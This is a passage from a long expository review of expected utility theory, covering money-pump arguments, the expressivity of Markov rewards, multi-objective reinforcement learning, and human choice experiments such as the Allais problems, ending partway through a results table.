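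For a two-step example, suppose the designer of a delivery robot gives a delivery a utility of 5, sweeping the depot a utility of 1, and recharging a utility of −1 because electricity costs money. The designer also gives recharging and then delivering a utility of 1.5. A delivery after recharging therefore adds 2.5 instead of 5, which makes γ 0.5 for recharging. By the formula, recharging and then sweeping must have a utility of −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

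When γ is 0.5, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the two lotteries have equal value. A 2/3 chance of recharging and delivering and a 1/3 chance of just sweeping is worth 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1, or about 1.33. A 2/3 chance of recharging and sweeping and a 1/3 chance of just delivering is worth 2/3 × (−0.5) + 1/3 × 5, also about 1.33. The preferences determine the discount, which can differ from step to step, so the designer can't choose it freely.

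Now suppose the robot serves North Street and South Street, and the designer wants both to get a delivery. One delivery to either street has a utility of 1, one to each street has a utility of 2, and two to the same street have a utility of 1. After a delivery to North Street, a delivery to South Street adds 1, which requires γ to be 1, but another delivery to North Street adds nothing, which requires γ to be 0. No Markov reward fits these preferences, although they meet the other four conditions. The designer can solve the problem here by letting the reward depend on which street the robot served last, but that adds memory to the description of each step.

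### Can an agent that breaks the conditions be exploited?

The theorem does not give an agent a reason to meet the conditions. The best-known attempt to supply a reason is the money-pump argument, according to which an agent that violates the conditions will pay for something it could have kept for free.

Gustafsson gives the example of a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. The professor holds contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less.

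A professor who knew the dean's plan could stop partway, so Gustafsson constructs a scheme that works even against foresight. The professor holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, which they would accept because they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and since the professor prefers B to C, they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B. If the professor prefers A to B by more than $20, paying is the better choice, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

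A similar scheme works against some violations of independence. Someone may prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. An exploiter runs the one-in-three gamble in two stages. The person first has a two-in-three chance of getting a ticket, which then has an even chance of winning $3 million. If they get the ticket, the exploiter offers to buy it for $1 million before the second stage. The person knows in advance that they would accept, which would leave them with the two-in-three chance of $1 million that they like less. They therefore pay the exploiter before the first stage to withdraw the offer, although they could refuse it later for free.

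For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost" a money pump. Someone who won't accept any risk of death to get a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove even the tiniest risk. The exploiter gives up almost nothing, but the buyer does get a little safety in return.

Completeness is the most fiercely disputed of the four conditions, partly because Gustafsson's full case for the other three assumes it. Some writers on AI safety have also used money-pump arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Thornley objects that the theorem contains nothing about exploitation, and that money-pump arguments rest on further assumptions that may be false.

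Suppose the owner of the wedding album swaps it for the Fabergé egg, then pays a dollar to swap the egg back for the album. The owner's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Gustafsson agrees that this is not enough, and adds a principle of precaution, which forbids moving to a position where you might do worse and cannot do better. The owner now faces up to four offers, which again stop once one is accepted: pay $1 and keep the album, pay $2 and keep the album, take the egg in exchange, or take the egg in exchange and pay $1.

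The owner could accept or refuse the fourth offer. An owner who refuses the third could therefore end up with the egg minus $1, and with nothing better than the egg, so the precaution principle favours taking the egg. The second offer is a choice between the album minus $2 and the egg, and again the owner could choose either. An owner who refuses the first offer could then end up with the album minus $2, and with nothing preferable to the album minus $1, so by the precaution principle the owner pays the dollar.

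Thornley replies that the owner can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An owner who refuses to pay $1 will then refuse to pay $2, and an owner who refuses the egg will refuse the egg minus a dollar. The owner ends up with the album or the egg and pays nothing. Thornley shows that if an agent has transitive strict preferences and knows which offers are coming, it never has to act against its preferences to follow this policy.

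Gustafsson argues that rationality does not require policies of this kind, because an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost and should not affect the current choice. That may be right about ideally rational people, but it is much weaker as a prediction about machines, since a designer can program such a policy whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

John Wentworth and David Lorell nevertheless concluded in *Why not subagents* that an agent must maximise utility to avoid such losses. Thornley replied that they had considered only one rule, under which an agent refuses a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option lower. An album owner following that rule refuses to swap the album for the egg, and so misses a later chance to swap the egg for the album plus a dollar. An owner who plans ahead makes both swaps and ends up with the album and an extra dollar.

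Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general answer, proving that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses even under uncertainty. These agents choose among whole plans and exclude any plan that is worse than another acceptable one. Critics worry about "trammelling", in which a long series of choices makes such an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. A commenter on the paper objected that this only moves all the trammelling to the first step. The objection is fair for a single walk, but over many walks, a mule that sometimes picks hay and sometimes water, and still does so when offered slightly more hay, behaves differently from a mule with complete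 preferences.

The dispute remains open. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend the argument to people who prefer known odds to unknown ones. Such a person would rather bet on red from an urn that is half red than on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix. Elga and Gustafsson show that such people will sometimes pay to avoid learning a fact because, whatever it turned out to be, they would then abandon the bet they now prefer. But the proof assumes complete preferences, and the two leave incomplete ones to Gustafsson's own arguments, including one still awaiting publication. They also grant that "many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability" still need answers.

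### Does everything maximise something?

If outcomes can be whole histories, every agent maximises some utility. For example, a robot might turn left when the next digit of π is odd and right when it is even. We can give every history in which the robot has followed the digits a utility of 0, and every other history −1. The reward r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h) is then 0 for each correct turn and −1 for the first wrong one, so the robot earns the highest possible total. These utilities meet all four conditions, but nobody could have written them without already knowing what the robot does. Giving every history a utility of 0 would also make the robot a maximiser, because all behaviours would score the same.

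Redescribing outcomes can also make preferences fit the conditions they seem to break. The cycle between home, Rome and the mountains disappears if staying at home and staying at home out of cowardice count as different outcomes. The mother's preference for a coin toss fits independence if a child getting the treat by a fair toss is a different outcome from that child getting it as the favourite. The professor could likewise escape the money pump by treating "A for $20" and "A for $20 when it could have been free" as different outcomes.

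Gustafsson rules this out by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. In his view, a person can rationally care about being a coward but not about having been money-pumped, because the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. This restriction gives the conditions some force, but it relies on a judgement about what is reasonable to care about, which cannot be derived from the theorem.

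A similar question arises when a modeller describes a simulation's rules as utility maximisation. Yamada (2026), in *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency*, simulates a society whose government pays a basic income in money that loses value over time. At each step, agents choose essential work, other work or no work. The program calculates a utility for each choice:

U = √(necessities covered) + β × √(money left over) − α × effort − penalty for unmet necessities

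Here β is the weight on savings, and α measures how much a particular agent dislikes work. The code picks essential work if its utility is at least as high as those of the other two options. Otherwise it picks other work if its utility is at least as high as that of no work, and no work if not. Yamada writes that these if-else rules are mathematically equivalent to taking the maximum.

Yamada is right about this code, because the code computes the three utilities before the rules compare them. Suppose β is 1 and each choice covers 9 units of necessities. Essential work leaves 4 units over and takes an effort of 2, other work leaves 1 and takes 0.5, and no work leaves 0 and takes 0. For an agent with an α of 1, the utilities are 3 for essential work, 3.5 for other work and 3 for no work, so it chooses other work. For an agent with an α of 0.5, they are 4, 3.75 and 3, so it chooses essential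 work.

A modeller can turn any if-else rule into utility maximisation by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the rule selects and 0 to everything else. For a rule such as "work if savings are below a month's rent, otherwise stay at home", that utility function would add nothing. Yamada's function, however, contains information that the if-else lines do not, so modellers can use it to predict what agents will do when policy changes. In the simulation, the lowest level of essential work falls sharply once shops and landlords accept the decaying money for more than a certain share of necessities, largely regardless of how much the government pays. Real workers might respond differently, especially since Yamada deliberately leaves out social norms and any satisfaction that people find in work.

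How much the claim that an agent maximises utility rules out therefore depends on what its utility may depend on.

| What the utility may depend on | What the claim rules out |
|---|---|
| The whole history, with no restrictions | Nothing |
| Outcomes that the modeller defines beforehand | Cycles, preferential gaps and violations of independence or continuity among those outcomes |
| A Markov reward for each step | Also goals such as serving both streets, unless each step records enough of the past |
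| A formula with fixed terms and weights | Every choice except those with the highest score |

Economists can use shopping data to test the version of the theory in which outcomes are defined in advance. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) analyses supermarket scanner records using an index that Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, which measures how much money a trader could extract from a shopper's inconsistent purchases. Suppose a packet of tea costs $2 and a packet of coffee $1, and the prices swap the next week. A shopper buys four packets of tea in the first week and four of coffee in the second, spending $8 each time. A trader who bought each drink at $1 and sold it to the shopper at $2 would make $8 on sales of $16, or 50%. No utility function that depends only on the amounts of tea and coffee, and rises with both, fits these purchases. A function that also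 depended on the week could fit them, but adding the week after seeing the purchases would invite Hodgson's objection that the theory is unfalsifiable.

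## Goals that a single reward cannot express

The goal of delivering to both North Street and South Street is easy to understand, but no Markov reward can express it. Since 2021, researchers have been studying which other goals have this problem, how a designer can detect it, and what can replace a single reward.

### Tasks without a reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to a learning agent. They call the designer Alice and the agent Bob. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

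- **A set of acceptable policies.** Each policy is either acceptable or not.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might pick out some great policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and leave the rest unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

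A reward expresses the task if the totals it produces agree with Alice's description. If she describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, the strict version of this test requires all of them to tie for the highest expected total. A looser version only requires every acceptable policy to have a higher expected total than every unacceptable one.

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks of each kind have no Markov reward. In their main example, the agent must take a different action in each of two states. For instance, a robot might carry a speaker back and forth between the two rooms of a café. On each visit it plays one piece, either jazz or classical, and then moves to the other room regardless of which it played. The owner wants jazz in one room and classical in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which.

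Let J₁ and C₁ be the rewards for jazz and classical in room 1, and J₂ and C₂ the rewards in room 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits to room 1 have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or 5.26, and those to room 2 have a total weight of 4.74.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Classical | Yes | 5.26 J₁ + 4.74 C₂ |
| Classical | Jazz | Yes | 5.26 C₁ + 4.74 J₂ |
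| Jazz | Jazz | No | 5.26 J₁ + 4.74 J₂ |
| Classical | Classical | No | 5.26 C₁ + 4.74 C₂ |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to the same sum as the totals of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger. Therefore, no choice of rewards can express the owner's wish under either version of the test.

With the same sum, the two versions can give different results. Suppose the owner would accept anything except classical music in both rooms. If the other three policies tie, classical in both rooms must tie with them, so this goal fails the strict test. It passes the looser test, because a higher reward for jazz in each room puts classical in both rooms last.

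In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. For instance, the owner might insist on what the robot would play in the other room even though the door between the rooms is jammed. Bowling and colleagues object that this is not a failure of reward, because both policies lead to the same histories and someone whose goals concern outcomes has no reason to prefer either. They also doubt that a goal should be defined by behaviour, since an agent whose goal is a policy only has to carry it out, which requires little intelligence.

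The objection answers the jammed door example but not the café example, where the four policies produce different music. Bowling and colleagues say the café example violates their fifth condition, because whether jazz is better in room 2 depends on what the robot played in room 1. If the description of each state includes the last piece played, the owner can express the goal by rewarding every change of style.

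People also have goals that depend on what an agent could do, not only on what it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, even if it never needs to. They prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express such goals.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

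Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists the neighbours of the set, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each neighbour, it calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight.
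3. It multiplies these frequencies by the unknown rewards to get each policy's total. It then requires the acceptable policies to tie and to beat every neighbour by at least a margin ε.
4. It uses linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, to make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, it returns the rewards. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

A reward only has to rank the acceptable policies above their neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must pass through a neighbour that is at least as good as the policy it started from. In the café example, the neighbours are jazz in both rooms and classical in both rooms. Adding up the requirements gives 2ε ≤ 0, which is impossible because ε is positive, so the algorithm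 reports that no reward can express the goal.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but with 20 states and four actions there are already over a trillion policies, so Alice could not write out a full ranking. She also has to know the environment exactly. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. If rewards can take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method for every case.

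To measure how often rewards fail, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. More sets passed the looser test than the strict one, and fewer passed as the acceptable policies became less alike. The café example is therefore not an isolated case, but the results don't show how often designers will run into the problem, because the sets were drawn at random rather than chosen for a purpose.

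In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where it slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted only two very cautious policies, in which the agent steers in a safe direction when next to the fire and relies on slips to make progress. The agent quickly learned one of these policies with the reward that the algorithm designed, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The fast learning is unsurprising because the designed reward already contained a great deal of information about the answer.

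A designer who knows exactly what the agent should do in every state doesn't face this problem. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. The café owner could settle for jazz in room 1 and classical in room 2, and reward just that. But Skalse and Abate argue that rankings matter more in practice, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

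### What weighted sums lose

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum, but maximising that sum can miss the option most people would choose.

Suppose a mobile clinic serves two villages. It can spend the day in one village and treat all of that village's patients, or split the day between them, lose some time travelling, and treat 40% of the patients in each. The plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the first village has weight w and the second 1 − w, the plans have weighted sums of w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights gives the balanced plan the highest sum.

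Taking the lower of the two scores selects the third plan, since the plans then score 0, 0 and 0.4. But the clinic could also toss a coin each morning to decide which village to visit, and the value of that plan depends on when the designer takes the lower score.

| Plan | Weighted sum, equal weights | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each day's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First village only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
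| Second village only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If patients can wait a day or two, the coin toss is better than the balanced plan because it reaches half the patients in each village on average. The balanced plan is better if patients need treatment the same day, since the coin toss leaves one of the villages with nothing each day. *AETDICE* (2026), a framework for multi-objective learning, treats judging by the average over many days and judging by each day's result as the two main standards of optimality when objectives are not combined by a weighted sum.

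Taking the lower of the averages breaks independence, much as the mother with one treat did, because a coin toss between two plans worth 0 is worth 0.5. Averaging each day's lower score meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, since it gives every complete day one number and averages those numbers. An agent with that goal still maximises expected utility, but it can't do so with a Markov reward that ignores what happened earlier in the day.

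In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) give a two-step example in which an agent does better if it knows what reward it has already received. The agent has two objectives, and its score is the lower of its two totals. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and at the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that knows its first reward can always choose the other one and finish with (4, 4), for a score of 4. An agent that sees only its current state chooses wrongly half the time and finishes with 0 on one objective, so its score averages 2.

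Designers usually solve this by adding the rewards so far to the description of the state. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent then needs its rewards after training as well, which earlier work had overlooked. This is no problem in a video game, but developers often train robots with motion sensors or thermal cameras that won't be available when the robot is in use. An agent could estimate its rewards instead, but in the example the estimate after the first step would always be (2, 2), which doesn't help it make the next choice. If a route that reliably ends in (3, 3) were also available, the agent should take it if it can't observe its rewards and ignore it otherwise.

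Designers can also combine the objectives at every step, as ordinary reinforcement learning does by default. If a run yields (4, 0) and then (0, 4), the lower score is 0 at each step, but the lower total over the whole run is 4. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends combining objectives at each step when particular moments matter, for example to penalise a dangerous combination of conditions, and over whole runs when the goal is fairness or limited risk.

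Skalse and Abate prove that, if the states and the discount stay the same, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards produces the same ranking. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot reproduce a ranking of policies by their lowest average score on any of the rewards, by strict priority among them, or by the number of targets the policies meet.

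### Is one reward enough?

These results bear on whether one reward is enough for intelligence, as Silver and colleagues claim and Vamplew and colleagues dispute. Silver and colleagues rely on weighted combinations, but Vamplew and colleagues object that no weights favour options like the balanced plan and that no single number can represent a strict priority.

A defender of single rewards could include in the state a record of the patients treated in each village, then give the agent the lower of the two villages' scores as its reward at the end of the day. This works when the goal concerns the outcome of each run. It comes close when the goal concerns averages across runs, if the designer treats a whole year as one run. It doesn't work for strict priorities, however much information the state includes.

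Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have to manage hunger, thirst and pain, which call for responses on very different timescales. Brain activity associated with the value of food increases with hunger, so even if the brain measured all its drives on a common scale, their relative weights would keep changing. But as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, a single reward can account for these changes if it depends on how hungry the animal is, which weakens the argument.

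That paper puts more weight on the body's lethal limits, arguing that a drive is more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. But a reward that stops at death already gives an agent a strong reason to stay within those limits. The paper's example of gathering food while keeping risk within a fixed budget is harder to express as a single reward, because a cap on the probability of death conflicts with independence in the same way as the delivery company's cap on complaints.

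The theorems on either side don't show whether one reward could produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues' claim is about abilities, and an agent might develop language or planning while pursuing a goal that omits much of what its designer wants. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They also grant that evolution, which selects for reproductive success alone, created animals with many drives. But they argue that an artificial agent would have to restructure itself to develop many drives, and that designers will find it easier to specify several rewards directly.

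Their practical argument is stronger. The engineers who build a self-driving car are rarely experts in ethics or law, and they may not be responsible for its accidents. If the car's training keeps travel time, energy use and expected harm separate, someone else can choose the trade-off later. After an accident, investigators can also examine which trade-off the car made and what a different one would have led to, which they could not learn from a single total.

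### Alternatives and their costs

Choosing the trade-off late requires an agent that has already learned many policies. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns a policy for every plausible trade-off, an overseer selects one, the agent carries it out, and the overseer reviews the outcome and adjusts the choice. Learning so many policies takes a lot of computation. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared ways of learning them in a game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are further away and every step carries a penalty, so the trade-offs have the same awkward shape as the clinic's.

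Shah and Jeewa tested agents on a grid with a submarine, a much simpler setting than a car in traffic. They trained agents separately for eleven pairs of weights, using either weighted sums or a rule that measures the distance from an ideal point. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in one run. All the methods ended up about equal in the total area their solutions covered, but Pareto Q-learning got there much sooner. The weighted methods often lost good solutions found earlier in training. However, Pareto Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with entries for every state and action, which takes too much memory in larger environments.

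Designers can also use several Markov rewards and set a minimum total for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one lead to the same behaviour.

Miura's solution to the two-state problem also works for the café. Jazz earns (0, 0) and classical earns (1, −1). The totals must be at least 2 and −8, which in effect requires some classical music but not too much. Both acceptable policies meet these minimums, with totals of about (4.74, −4.74) and (5.26, −5.26). Jazz in both rooms earns (0, 0) and fails the first minimum, while classical in both rooms earns (10, −10) and fails the second.

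This changes the decision rule as well as the reward, because the agent has to satisfy limits and no longer maximises anything. The result does not rank the acceptable policies, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding the rewards. There may need to be as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The method can also fail to exclude random policies. A robot that picks its music by coin toss has totals of (5, −5) and passes, although it often plays the same style in both rooms. No other rewards or minimums would exclude it without also excluding an acceptable policy, since its totals always lie halfway between those of the two acceptable policies.

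More commonly, designers maximise one reward subject to limits on the others. The best policy may then have to randomise. If the delivery company's only options were the plan with 14 parcels and two complaints and the plan with four parcels and none, it would do best to choose between them at random. The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

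A strict order of priority avoids both complications. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome that no gain can outweigh, like the doctor's betrayal of a patient. They prove that if preferences meet the other conditions, the agent needs exactly two numbers: the probability of avoiding that outcome and, to break ties, the expected utility if it is avoided. Under mild assumptions on discounting, there is a policy that is best from every starting point without randomising.

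If an agent ranks safety strictly above delivery, no number of extra deliveries can compensate for a higher risk of an accident. A plan that delivers one parcel with an accident risk of 0.0010% ranks above a plan that delivers a thousand with a risk of 0.0011%. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals without any trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and they offer no new training method. Learned estimates of risk are also almost never exactly equal, so an agent that followed the order literally would hardly ever consider its second priority. Wray and colleagues' 2015 algorithm addresses this by allowing some slack on each objective, which reintroduces some trade-off.

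Finally, the reward can depend on history. A reward machine tracks which stage a task has reached and gives different rewards at different stages. For the two streets it needs four stages: no deliveries yet, North Street only, South Street only, and both. A delivery is rewarded with 1 only if it moves the machine to a new stage. With 20 streets, the same approach needs 2²⁰ stages, or more than a million. Temporal logic offers a more compact notation, such as "eventually North Street and eventually South Street". But such a formula is either true or false of a whole run, so a robot that serves one street gets no more credit than one that serves neither.

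*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying goals. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express goals that the other cannot. The most expressive methods are probably too hard to optimise in general, and none of the 17 is both highly expressive and easy to train agents with. Many techniques for learning a reward from human judgements assume a Markov reward, so a designer who switches to another method may be unable to use them.

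Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that the field arguably chose its standard way of adding up rewards because it makes computation easy. In their comparison of goal languages, they list satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, as more expressive than a Markov reward, but they list how well it lends itself to computation as "unknown".

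## What choice experiments with people show

While a designer can decide what an artificial agent should want and then look for a reward that expresses it, researchers who study people have to infer what produced the choices they observe. Most of their evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between gambles with stated prizes and probabilities, or divide money with a stranger.

### The Allais problems and prospect theory

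In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices designed to challenge expected utility theory. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes. The prizes were hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Majority choice |
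|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | Safer (82%) |
| Second | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | Riskier (83%) |

The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. If nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the safer option in the first problem requires u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). Choosing the riskier option in the second problem requires the reverse inequality. No utility function for money fits both choices, yet 61% of the participants made both. Those participants violated independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

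A defender of utility maximisation can reply that people care about more than money. Suppose each pound has a utility of 1, and getting nothing after turning down a certain prize feels as bad as losing £1,000. The riskier option in the first problem is then worth 825 + 1,584 − 10 = 2,399, just less than the certain 2,400. In the second problem nobody turns down a certain prize, so the riskier option is worth more, at 825 compared with 816.

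This disappointment term fits the Allais problems but not another pair from the same study. Of 66 people, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, while 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. In both problems the larger prize is twice as big and half as likely, so under expected utility a person who prefers the gamble with the smaller prize in one should prefer it in the other. The disappointment term can't explain the switch because it applies only when a prize is certain, and neither problem has a certain prize.

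Economists had also used the shape of the utility curve to explain why people buy insurance. If each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, people will pay an insurer more than their average loss. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine a policy barely worth its price, then offered them an alternative at half the premium. If a loss occurred, there was a 50% chance that the customer would pay the other half and the insurer would cover the whole loss, and a 50% chance that the insurer would refund the premium and cover nothing. Anyone with a utility curve of this shape should want the alternative, but 80% of the students refused it.

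Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's proposal, changes two parts of the expected utility calculation. People value gains and losses from a reference point instead of their total wealth, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. They also use decision weights in place of probabilities. In the revised version by Tversky and Kahneman (1992), people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

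The weights can explain another result from 1979. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. If 3,000 for certain is worth 1, then by the 1992 estimates 4,000 for certain is worth 1.288. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.607, so the first gamble is worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.78, and people take the certain 3,000. The weights for 20% and 25% are 0.261 and 0.291, so the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.34 and people prefer it to the 25% chance of 3,000, which is worth 0.29.

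In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues gave 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the pooled data, 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems replicated, although most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest effect was the tendency to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices and expected utility for 44%. Part of that gap arises because prospect theory is more flexible. In a pair like the Allais problems, two of the four possible combinations of answers are consistent with expected utility and three with prospect theory. People who answered at random would therefore conform to prospect theory 75% of the time and to expected utility 50% of the time, which is still more than the 44% observed.

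Whether people show the Allais paradox depends heavily on how the experiment is designed. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalyse 83 experiments and call the paradox fragile. For example, when John Conlisk offered hypothetical millions in 1989, 44% of participants showed Allais's pattern and 7% showed the reverse. When he split the same gambles into three steps, 11% showed Allais's pattern and 17% showed the reverse.

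The reverse pattern is also common when the riskier option splits probability more evenly between the top prize and nothing. Allais's riskier option takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives ten to the top prize and one to getting nothing. In an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues that split the probability almost equally, 56% of participants showed the reverse pattern and 3% showed Allais's. Both patterns violate independence, so these results are a problem for Allais's account of why people depart from expected utility, without supporting the theory itself.

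### Errors, effort and stakes

People might maximise expected utility but make mistakes. Suppose someone prefers the certain 3,000, but random errors lead them to choose the gamble 20% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, while the errors stay as large as before. In the standard logit model of errors, the person then chooses the safer option only 59% of the time. An experimenter could mistake this drop for a change in preference. But in this model the share choosing the safer option cannot fall from 80% to below half, even in a group whose members have different utilities. In Kahneman and Tversky's sample it fell to 35%.

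The effect of dividing the probabilities, called the common-ratio effect, does not appear in every experiment. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found it in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no systematic effect in 43, and the reverse effect in 15.

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate preferences from errors. They asked 900 people what would make two options equally good, first with the original probabilities and then with the reduced ones. Under expected utility, the two answers should agree on average. They found no systematic preference of the kind that Kahneman and Tversky's results suggest.

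Their method is now in dispute. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues that valuation tests are themselves biased and recommends a stricter test based on choices. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tests many more combinations of prizes and probabilities and finds new regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility cannot explain. The argument about errors has weakened one classic piece of evidence against expected utility, but these regularities show that people's departures from it are not just random.

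Thinking also takes effort, so someone who puts little thought into a trivial gamble may still be maximising utility if effort lowers utility. If that explains the Allais pattern, the pattern should become rarer as the prizes grow. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with students in Nairobi. The prizes were 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings for some participants and 10,000 and 50,000 for others. The largest prize was worth about $400, several months' income for a typical participant. Everyone playing for real money made only one choice, so no other gamble could affect it.

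People departed further from expected utility when the stakes were higher. Hypothetical choices about large prizes also predicted real choices about large prizes better than real choices about small prizes did. This is strong evidence against lack of effort as the explanation of the Allais pattern, and it fits Allais's view that certainty matters most when the prize is large compared with a person's wealth.

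Effort may matter more when people have to work out what someone else will do. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network predicted these decisions better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did. People's ability to find the best response depended heavily on how complex the game was.

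### Ten thousand gambles

Kahneman and Tversky chose their problems to expose violations of expected utility, so their percentages cannot show how well the theory predicts choices in general. Researchers can measure that with larger datasets. *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) released over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared whole classes of theory on 9,831 problems.

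Instead of assuming a formula for the utility curve, the researchers had a neural network learn the curve that made expected utility predict choices best, so a poor fit could not be blamed on a badly chosen curve. A second network learned both the values and the decision weights for prospect theory. A third, unrestricted network could use any information about the two gambles. The researchers then tested each model on problems left out of its training.

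| Model | Problems in which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
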